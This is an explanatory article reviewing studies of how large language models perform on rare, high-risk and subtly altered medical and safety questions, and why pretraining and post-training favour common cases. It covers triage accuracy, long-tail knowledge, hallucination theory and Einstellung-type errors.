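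*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on questions about breathing problems. Unlike the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, it allows a comparison between high-risk questions and others in the same field. On 50 high-risk responses each, ChatGPT-5.5 gave correct or acceptable triage advice 84% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 72% and Grok 4.1 62%. On the other 100 responses, the rates calculated from the totals were 91%, 87% and 82%. All three models did worse on the high-risk questions, although ChatGPT-5.5's gap is small enough to be chance. They under-triaged 8%, 16% and 22% of the high-risk cases. The high-risk questions were not necessarily rare, so the results support the claim that chatbots do worse on dangerous questions, but not that they do worse on rare ones.

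Those rates need to be compared with those of the services patients would otherwise use. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line. Both chatbots recommended hospital for all five emergencies. The NHS checker missed one, acute glaucoma, and recommended a call with a nurse instead. Five vignettes are too few to establish that chatbots are safer, and most were well-known emergencies, such as stroke and sepsis, of the kind ChatGPT Health also handled well.

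### When a person does the asking

In all of these tests, researchers wrote the messages. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the public write them instead. The study recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a scenario, such as a sudden severe headache, as if it were happening to them. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Three groups used a chatbot, each running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The team collected the answers between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old.

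The team also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models, and checked what the models had said in the conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
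| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

After their conversations, fewer than 34.5% of participants in each chatbot group named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group, which used web search, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, and all of them tended to underestimate the urgency.

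The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Much of that drop probably came from participants leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine never did. A doctor would have questioned them, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

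The details participants left out do not fully explain the drop in the chatbots' performance. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a chatbot advised calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, although all the participants were in the United Kingdom.

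The second loss was larger and happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. A chatbot that lists a brain haemorrhage beside migraine hasn't made clear which possibility the patient should act on.

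Common ways of testing chatbots without people would have missed most of this. The models usually passed medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions, sometimes scoring above 80% where participants scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

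The trial provides mainly indirect evidence about rare questions, because its scenarios described common conditions. Bean and colleagues warn that rare or less typical ones could give different results. The participants were also paid volunteers who were not really ill. A person in pain may describe the symptoms more fully than a volunteer does, or may be too frightened to describe them clearly.

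### Incomplete and complete information

Patients usually ask for help before anyone has examined them. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have more trouble at that stage. The team, at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, used 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model starts with the symptoms and has to give a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain them. It then chooses tests, gives a final diagnosis once it has more information, and plans treatment.

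The 21 models ranged from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Their failure rates often exceeded 80% on differential diagnosis and were lowest on the final diagnosis. The 80% figure does not mean that chatbots are wrong four times out of five when information is incomplete.

The researchers asked the model to select every correct option for each question and counted any mistake as a failure. A model that listed five of six possible conditions failed, as did one that listed all six and added a seventh. Under this rule, a model that judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would fail the whole question 83% of the time.

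Every model averaged between 81% and 90% accuracy across all the questions, on a measure that appears to give partial credit. On that measure, the models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, a much smaller weakness than the failure rate suggests.

It is less certain whether incomplete information causes the failures on early questions. Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on a single answer too early, where a doctor would keep several possibilities open. But the early questions probably also had more correct options than the final ones, which makes a perfect answer harder however much the model knows. The failure rate also doesn't distinguish between missing a condition and including an extra one. Missing a dangerous condition can lead to under-triage, while including an unnecessary one may only lead to another test.

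The researchers left optional reasoning modes and web search off, so the newer models could probably do better in ordinary use. However, the cases are public, and the models may have seen them in training, which could have raised their scores. No doctors took the test for comparison.

### Hazards in the laboratory

Similar weaknesses appear outside medicine. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on the dangers of laboratory work. The newest, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios, in which the model must identify the hazards or predict the consequences of a mistake.

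GPT-4o answered 86.6% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 70% on identifying the hazards in a scenario. Multiple-choice questions include the danger among the options, whereas in a scenario, as in a real laboratory, the model has to notice a danger that nobody has mentioned. Models found it easier to predict what would happen if something went wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.9%.

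The models were also better at general hazards than at those specific to the situation. They averaged 70% on the most common hazards in a scenario, but 53% on the dangers of improper operation and 56% on the accidents most likely to happen. Zhou and colleagues found that the models tended to overemphasise a few hazards that looked serious and neglect others. In one multiple-choice question, GPT-4o had to find the pair of chemicals whose combined toxicity is greater than the sum of their separate effects. It chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride because both damage the liver, but their effects only add up. The correct answer was alcohol with chlorinated solvents.

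GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored highest on hazard identification, at 67.9%, largely because it listed more hazards and so included more of the expected ones. When the researchers required every model to list the same number, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it. A long list is less useful to someone in a laboratory, who has to decide which hazard to deal with first.

### Diagnosis is a different task from triage

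The best evidence in favour of chatbots comes from diagnosis. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues in which language models working alone solved diagnostic problems better than physicians, including those who had a model to help them. Bean and colleagues do not say that the problems involved rare diseases, so the result doesn't show how well models recognise them.

There are good reasons to expect models to do well on rare diseases. A doctor may see a given rare disease once in a career or never, while a model can learn from published descriptions of thousands. Many rare diseases also have an unusual combination of features that narrows the possible diagnoses once someone has recorded it.

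But skill at diagnosis doesn't guarantee good triage. In the Oxford trial, Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming a relevant condition (99.2%) and the worst at choosing the level of care (48.8%). Both results came from the same scenarios, with all the information supplied.

One reason is that a diagnosis can be correct while the advice that seems to follow from it is dangerous. Suppose a patient with a severe headache has a 95% chance of migraine, making it the best diagnosis, and a 5% chance of a bleed around the brain. Suppose also that an unnecessary trip to hospital does 1 unit of harm and staying at home with a bleed does 100. The expected harm is 0.95 units from going to hospital and 5 from staying at home, so the patient should go even though the cause is probably harmless. With these invented harm values, hospital is the better choice whenever the chance of a bleed is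 above about 1%.

Tests of diagnosis also tend to give chatbots information that is missing in triage. Rao and colleagues' vignettes included examination findings and laboratory results. A patient at home at night may have only a thermometer and a vague description of the pain, and the chatbot must decide whether to advise waiting before anyone can find out more. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the ChatGPT Health study and the Oxford trial, Ranji argues that human clinicians are still better than chatbots at real-world triage. This is his judgment as a clinician, since neither study had doctors and chatbots triage the same patients.

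Researchers could directly compare diagnosis and judgments of urgency by testing both on the same rare diseases. They could give doctors and chatbots the full records and ask for a diagnosis, then give other doctors, and chatbots in new conversations, only what the patient knew on the first evening and ask what to do. If chatbots matched the doctors at diagnosis but did worse at deciding what to do, the problem would be judging urgency from incomplete information, and more medical text about rare diseases would do little to fix it.

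## Why does training serve common cases better than rare ones?

Pretraining fits a model to what people have written, and how much people write about a subject has little to do with how dangerous a mistake about it would be. The model gets many thousands of chances to learn the capital of France, and perhaps one to learn that a particular gully ends in a cliff.

### How the pretraining loss weights text

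During pretraining, developers adjust the weights to minimise a number called the loss. For a piece of text *x*, the loss is −log *p̂*(*x*), where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to that text. It is close to zero if the probability is close to 1, and it grows as the probability falls. The overall loss is the average over all the training text:

loss = average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training text

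A sentence that appears 10,000 times in the training data counts 10,000 times in the loss. Suppose training raises the probability of the right word in a sentence from 10% to 90%. With natural logarithms, this lowers the loss by about 2.2 each time the sentence occurs. The total reduction is about 22,000 for a sentence that occurs 10,000 times and about 22 for one that occurs ten times. The loss formula does not include the harm a wrong answer could do to someone who acts on it.

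A model with unlimited capacity and training would learn rare facts despite this weighting, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the text everywhere. But real models have limited capacity, and developers train them in small steps. Badhe and colleagues explain that a fact's average effect on the model's weights is proportional to how often it appears, and that later updates from common material often overwrite the few from a rare fact. The model can also lower its loss by learning a generic answer. They give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may describe as a peasant because most people there were peasants.

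### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's accuracy on a question depends on the amount of relevant text in its training data. They used models whose training text was public, so they could count the documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

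A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there, so the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents answered the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Counts of documents that mention both the subject and the answer are therefore rough, but they predicted accuracy better than counts based on the subject alone. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject no longer predicted accuracy.

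The largest model tested was BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights. It answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Smaller models did worse overall but showed the same pattern. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on those questions.

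To test whether the documents caused the accuracy, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of web pages. They picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a new model on the remaining 70% or so of the collection. The new model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that those documents caused the accuracy. It did only slightly worse on rare questions, because the original model had already failed most of them. The experiment didn't test whether adding documents would improve accuracy on rare questions, but that is a reasonable inference from the results.

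More web pages of the usual kind may not help much, though, because a fact that is rare in one collection of training text is usually rare in the others. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections and found that they covered the same facts to a similar degree, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly as models grew. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 weights to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 as an example. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the sizes of the models tested, and developers have since changed much more than size.

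### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models have narrowed the gap considerably, but they still do worse on very rare subjects. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the references, and each model received a quality score between 0 and 1 for each topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size at 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

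Part of that difference comes from the task. When asked for ten works on climate change, a model can name any ten of more than a million, but to name ten on rural school dropout, it has to recall nearly a third of everything published. Those two topics are also the extremes, and across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with how much had been published (0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for all the models). It averaged 0.847, so it must have done well on most of the less common topics too.

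Smith and colleagues also fitted a formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. In it, quality rises with

1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S*

where *P* is the number of weights and *S* the number of published works on the topic. A topic ten times rarer therefore needs a model about twice as large to reach the same quality. Size and frequency together explain about 60% of the variation in scores. By extending the formula, Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is still a very large model, though far smaller than the ones Kandpal and colleagues' trend implied for a different task.

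The formula describes an association, because the number of published works is only a stand-in for the amount of training text. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. His co-authors tested the service against human judgments, excluding his ratings, and it never classified an invented reference as real.

The smallest models sometimes give a familiar name or title in place of a rare fact. Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, produced nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in its references on all 24 topics. One possible explanation is that a network stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts overlap and interfere. A common fact leaves a strong enough trace to stand out from the interference, but a rare one may not. A larger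 network has more room, so its facts interfere less. Smith and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

Two other papers find that frequency still matters. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that nanochat, a language model whose pretraining text is public, was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appear often in that text as on questions whose answers are rare in it. In *PretrainRL* (2026), accuracy on a set of factual questions was 13.1% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and 19.4% for one with 14 billion. After extra training aimed at factual recall, the smaller model reached 37.7%. How a model is trained can evidently matter more than its size, although the gain would be less impressive if the extra training covered the facts in the test.

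Outsiders can't make a count like Kandpal and colleagues' for most leading models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* notes that developers generally don't disclose their pretraining text, so researchers have to estimate exposure from public collections.

Some facts that a model seems not to know are stored in it but hard to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark. The models still often failed to recall them, particularly when the facts were rare or the question reversed the usual direction, such as by naming a daughter and asking for her parent instead of naming the parent and asking for the daughter. Reasoning before answering helped the models recall a substantial fraction of the facts they had missed.

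*LUMOS* (2026) found a similar weakness in smaller models, which could recognise a rare fact among multiple-choice options but couldn't reliably produce it themselves. Step-by-step reasoning left the gap between frequent and rare facts largely unchanged. These models had up to 32 billion weights, so the benefit of reasoning may depend on model size.

If these results hold more widely, a leading model's wrong answer about a rare disease could mean that it stored the relevant fact but failed to recall it. This explanation is less likely for a path that only two walkers have ever described, because benchmark writers choose facts they can check against a reliable source.

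### Why a base model gets some facts wrong

Even with perfect recall, a base model would still make errors about facts missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues analysed these errors in a 2025 preprint and in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). They show that producing true statements is, in a precise sense, harder than distinguishing them from false ones.

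Any language model can serve as a crude test of truth. One sets a cut-off, accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above the cut-off, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements. They then imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. The model's error rate when it writes its own statements satisfies

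error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a base model might give each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Each probability is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the test rejects every date, including the right one. It classifies all the false dates correctly, but true dates make up half the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. Here *δ* is zero and |*V*|/|*E*| is 1/364, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 99.7%, which is also how often a date picked at random would be wrong.

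Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face such a question by adapting a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, a good estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is 20%. The corresponding figure for training text is the singleton rate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

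A model can make these errors even if it remembers the facts it has seen only once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an ideal model that remembers every fact in its training text and guesses evenly among the possible answers to everything else. Its error rate is still close to the singleton rate, because all its errors concern facts absent from the training text. A real model will also forget some of what it has seen, which adds more errors.

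The word "about" covers calibration and two corrections. The first correction is 2/|*E*|, or about half a percentage point for birthdays. The second allows for chance and equals (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. In the birthday case, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% with a billion examples but below 8% with a million, so the theorem is most informative for very large training sets.

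The theorem also depends on some strong assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, meaning that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's.
- The model is calibrated in a limited sense: statements above the cut-off make up the same share of its output as of the training text. Minimising the loss pushes a model towards this, because if the shares differed, rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss.
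- Questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest that error rates could be even higher when it fails.

They also assume that the training text contains no mistakes. Errors on the web can add to hallucination, but hallucination would occur without them.

When the singleton rate is zero, there is no guaranteed minimum error rate, but a model can still make errors. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Publications also tend to appear in many places, such as CVs and other papers' references, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

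### Medicine and mountains are only partly arbitrary

Much of what a doctor or climber knows follows from general principles. A model that has learned how ulcers respond to stomach acid could work out that a long fast might harm someone with an ulcer, even if no text mentioned ulcers and fasting together. A model that has learned that snow softens in afternoon sun could warn of this on a mountain nobody has written about. The singleton theorem sets no minimum error rate for questions that can be answered from general principles, however rare they are.

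General principles are much less useful for finding out whether a gully ends in a cliff or whether the spring beside a hut has dried up. Many dangerous questions depend on both general principles and local facts. In the Tatras case, principles are enough to conclude that hikers without ropes should stay off a climbing ledge, but only text or a map about that particular peak shows that Świnicka Ławka is a climbing ledge.

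Nobody seems to have measured how far the results for trivia apply to other tasks. Kandpal and colleagues leave open whether frequency matters as much for those tasks, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether their formula holds for them. Badhe and colleagues cite one relevant medical study, MIMIC-RD, in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant signs. Without a comparable rate for common diseases, it is hard to know how much of that failure is due to rarity. Some of the models may have learned about the disease in training but failed to connect it to the signs in the prompt.

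Researchers could test these possibilities with a version of the retraining experiment. They could delete every document that mentions a rare complication, keep the textbooks that explain the underlying physiology, and retrain the model. If the new model still gave safe advice about the complication, training on general principles would have made up for the missing documents.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

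Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, so chatbots could avoid it even though base models must make some errors. They are responding to three works that argue hallucination is inevitable: a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, a 2024 *Scientific American* article by Lauren Leffer, and a 2025 *Nature* article by Nicola Jones.

A system that can abstain need not hallucinate. For example, a program could combine a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It would answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and do calculations such as 3 + 8. It would never hallucinate, because it would answer "I don't know" to everything else.

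This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program no longer imitates its training text. It outputs "I don't know" where the text would give a date. That makes it badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, though any confidence it reported could still be accurate. Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not have the same effect. The theorem already allows for such examples. On an unfamiliar question, the ideal model in its proof abstains only as often as the text would and guesses the rest of the time.

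The counter-example is less reassuring about useful chatbots because its program can decide when to abstain by checking whether its database contains an answer, whereas a language model has no list of the facts stored in its weights. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. A chatbot could avoid every hallucination by answering very few questions, but it would then be of little use to someone with chest pain.

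In OpenAI's web article, Kalai and colleagues accept that no model will ever be 100% accurate, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Training done after the base model is built can still affect whether a chatbot admits it doesn't know or invents an answer, and binary grading encourages it to invent one.

### What post-training adds

Developers can correct the balance in post-training, because they choose the examples and how to score them. If one real message in 10,000 concerns an emergency, but developers make emergencies one in every 100 training prompts, emergencies have 100 times the influence they would have in a random sample of messages. Developers can also score a dangerous reply much lower than a dull one.

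Unless training gives emergencies extra weight, they have little effect on the average score. If each reply gets a score between 0 and 1, raising one emergency reply from 0 to 1 adds as much to the total as raising 100 ordinary replies by 0.01 each. When ordinary prompts greatly outnumber emergencies, small improvements in style can raise the average more than a large improvement in safety.

Developers have said little publicly about how they set this balance. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, or whether the gap should be larger for a drug dose than for a film title.

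The claim that post-training favours common cases rests mostly on inference. Badhe and colleagues state that the models that grade replies learn from a small, high-quality dataset "heavily biased towards the head", meaning common material. Their survey cites other papers for this but doesn't report how many prompts in any developer's data concern emergencies. If developers sample their prompts from real conversations, most will be everyday requests, because that is mostly what people send. But developers can add or remove prompts before training, so the final mix doesn't have to match the sample.

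The evidence about whose ratings developers use is also indirect. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models trained on human feedback moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. This suggests that the ratings don't represent everyone who uses chatbots. It provides little evidence about whether the raters could spot bad advice on an asthma attack, which depends more on their medical training than on their politics.

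Even the direction of training's effect on answers to rare questions is uncertain. According to Badhe and colleagues, a model may learn to hedge or abstain on obscure questions because wrong answers lower its score, or it may settle into a generic style that leaves out unusual details. Someone with a rare problem would then get too little help or incomplete advice, respectively. Their survey doesn't measure how common either outcome is.

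Developers also can't simply teach a finished model all the rare facts it lacks. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new information reduced hallucinations at first but later increased them. Post-training seems to work better against widespread errors. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human or AI feedback reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but this doesn't show that the same methods work for rare errors.

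Developers sometimes give rare, severe cases special attention in health and crisis conversations. ChatGPT Health handled every textbook emergency correctly in the Mount Sinai tests, which could reflect targeted training but could equally reflect the enormous amount of text about conditions such as stroke. Its crisis-line banner is clearer evidence of special attention, because it exists only for people who may be at risk of suicide. However, the banner appeared inconsistently, and nobody has reported whether it depends on the model's training or on a separate program that scans the conversation.

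## Why do chatbots miss the unusual detail in a familiar-looking case?

A model can have all the knowledge a question requires and still answer it incorrectly because the question looks like a more common one. It gives the usual answer, even though one detail makes that answer wrong.

### The surgeon and the transfusion

Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang demonstrated this failure in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (*npj Digital Medicine*, July 2025). According to Mount Sinai, where two of them work, they gave several commercial models well-known puzzles and ethical dilemmas with a detail changed in each.

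One was a puzzle from the 1970s. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and at the hospital the surgeon exclaims, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people miss because they assume surgeons are men. The altered version stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, which left nothing to work out. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother.

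In another classic dilemma, doctors must decide whether to override religious parents who refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the altered version, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding them. The child would get the blood either way, but a hospital that followed this advice might start a legal fight with parents who had agreed to the transfusion.

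In its announcement, Mount Sinai describes the extent of these failures only as "some" and "many", and doesn't list the models, number of trials or error rates. The two examples therefore show that the failure happens, but not how often. Later studies measured the failure on larger sets of questions.

### Why the usual answer is usually right

A model learns from one set of examples and then answers questions that may differ from them. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. The altered surgeon puzzle is a small shift in wording, but it reverses the answer.

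Training may not prepare a model for the unusual detail. Suppose, as an invented example, that the training text contains the surgeon puzzle 1,000 times, and in one of those the surgeon is the father. A model could learn to answer "mother" whenever the familiar words appear, which would be right 99.9% of the time. It could also learn to check who the surgeon is, which would always be right, but the extra work would improve the answer in only one text out of 1,000. Training therefore does little to favor the second rule. If researchers then test the same model on a set of puzzles in which half are altered, the first rule's error rate rises from 0.1% to 50%.

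Real models learn more than a single rule like this. They also learn, from billions of other sentences, that a stated fact matters, which makes them more likely to answer correctly. Which tendency is stronger can vary from one question to the next.

The same thing could happen with an unusual medical case. It may explain why the asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health study got the advice that suits most flare-ups. A patient in that position can't correct for the shift because he doesn't know his case is unusual.

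### Taking away the expected answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six models on questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. They replaced the correct option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them, and the team compared each model's accuracy on the original and altered versions of those 68. The table shows the two models whose accuracy fell least and the one whose accuracy fell most.

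| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26.5 and 36.8 points. The medicine is the same in both versions, so Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that was reasoning should have done equally well on both. In one question, the original answer was "Reassurance". With that option removed, every remaining treatment or test was wrong for the patient, so a model had to reject them all.

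That argument is a little too strong. Rejecting every option is harder than recognising a correct one, even for someone who reasons well. Exam writers also seldom make "none" the right answer, so an unsure candidate has good reason to avoid it. Doctors would probably lose some marks too, but none took the test. The wide gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B is more informative because both faced the same format.

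### Questions written to trigger a habit

The *Einstellung* effect, which Abraham Luchins described in people in 1942, is the habit of applying a familiar method where it doesn't fit. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect in models. The questions require only basic medical knowledge, so that mistakes would be less likely to come from a lack of it.

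In one question, the patient takes a blood thinner, a drug that medical texts often mention alongside brain bleeds. But this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. GPT-4o still considered one possible, partly because the patient's brain-wave recording was abnormal. In another question, a doubtful blood pressure reading involves an amputated limb. The usual response to a doubtful reading is to repeat it, and OpenAI's o1 suggested doing so on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

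Other questions give a test result close to the usual treatment cut-off, then add a reason the cut-off doesn't apply to this patient. About half of them include an option to seek more information, and in some the right choice is to wait for a missing fact before acting.

On mARC-QA, the best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. The questions have no unaltered versions, so we can't calculate a before-and-after drop as in the MedQA test. Kim and colleagues also gave models 254 conventional clinical questions and describe the fall in accuracy on mARC-QA as striking, but they don't give a figure for it. The clearest figure is therefore the 14-point gap between the best model and the physicians.

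*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 95.6% to 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. These models are newer and took a different test, so their scores can't be directly compared with the earlier result. But scores this high make it unlikely that current models fail on basic questions because they lack medical knowledge.

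Kim and colleagues accept that their questions, such as one about a patient without a brain, are unlikely to come up in practice. They wrote the questions to find weaknesses, so the scores don't estimate how often a chatbot would make such mistakes with ordinary patients.

### Changing the evidence that decides a diagnosis

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic cases, in 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair describes a patient with one disease. The second keeps most of the description but replaces the evidence that separates this disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis changes. The main measure, the trap rate, counts only pairs in which the model got the first case right. It is the share of these in which the model wrongly gave the same diagnosis for the second case.

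| Model | First case correct | Both cases correct | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

The trap rate is hard to interpret because the models often got even the first case wrong. Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom two diseases were almost equally likely in the source data. A model that couldn't tell the two apart and picked one at random each time would have a trap rate of 50%, close to GPT-5's, without being stuck on either one.

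GPT-5 did worse than that comparison suggests, because it sometimes chose a third disease. Among the pairs where it got the first case right, it kept the old diagnosis in 52%, switched to the correct one in 29%, and chose something else in 19%. When it chose one of the two main candidates, it kept the old one 64% of the time, even though the evidence now favoured the other. A habitual answer would explain that preference, but random guessing would not.

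In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, its explanation left out the deciding symptom. In most of the others, it mentioned the symptom but did not consider it enough, and in the rest it explained the symptom away. The diseases that models missed most often included pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and early HIV infection. Their symptoms overlap with those of flu and anxiety, which are far more common, and missing a clot could be fatal.

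Chen and colleagues also argue that more capable models are more susceptible because they have learned the common patterns more thoroughly. Their results support this only weakly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had both high accuracy on the first case and high trap rates, but Qwen3-14B had a higher trap rate (54.2%) than the much larger Qwen3-235B (43.3%).

Making a model check the evidence helped somewhat. Qwen3-32B's trap rate fell from 43.5% to 38.3% when a procedure made it list the patient's symptoms, look up what distinguishes the candidate diseases, and ask what evidence was missing. The rate fell to 33.8% when the system could also draw on worked cases from the same source, though a chatbot would not normally have such close matches to a user's problem.

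### Do reasoning models still fail?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which should give it more chances to notice a changed detail. The two reasoning models in the MedQA test, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage on 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of them, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o. It solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and missed three that GPT-4o solved. o3 is also a newer model, which may explain some of the difference.

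Even so, o3 failed on four in ten of the altered puzzles, though leading models were almost perfect on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4% of the altered puzzles and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54.4%. Together with GPT-5's results on the paired diagnoses, these scores are good evidence that reasoning models released in 2025 still had the problem.

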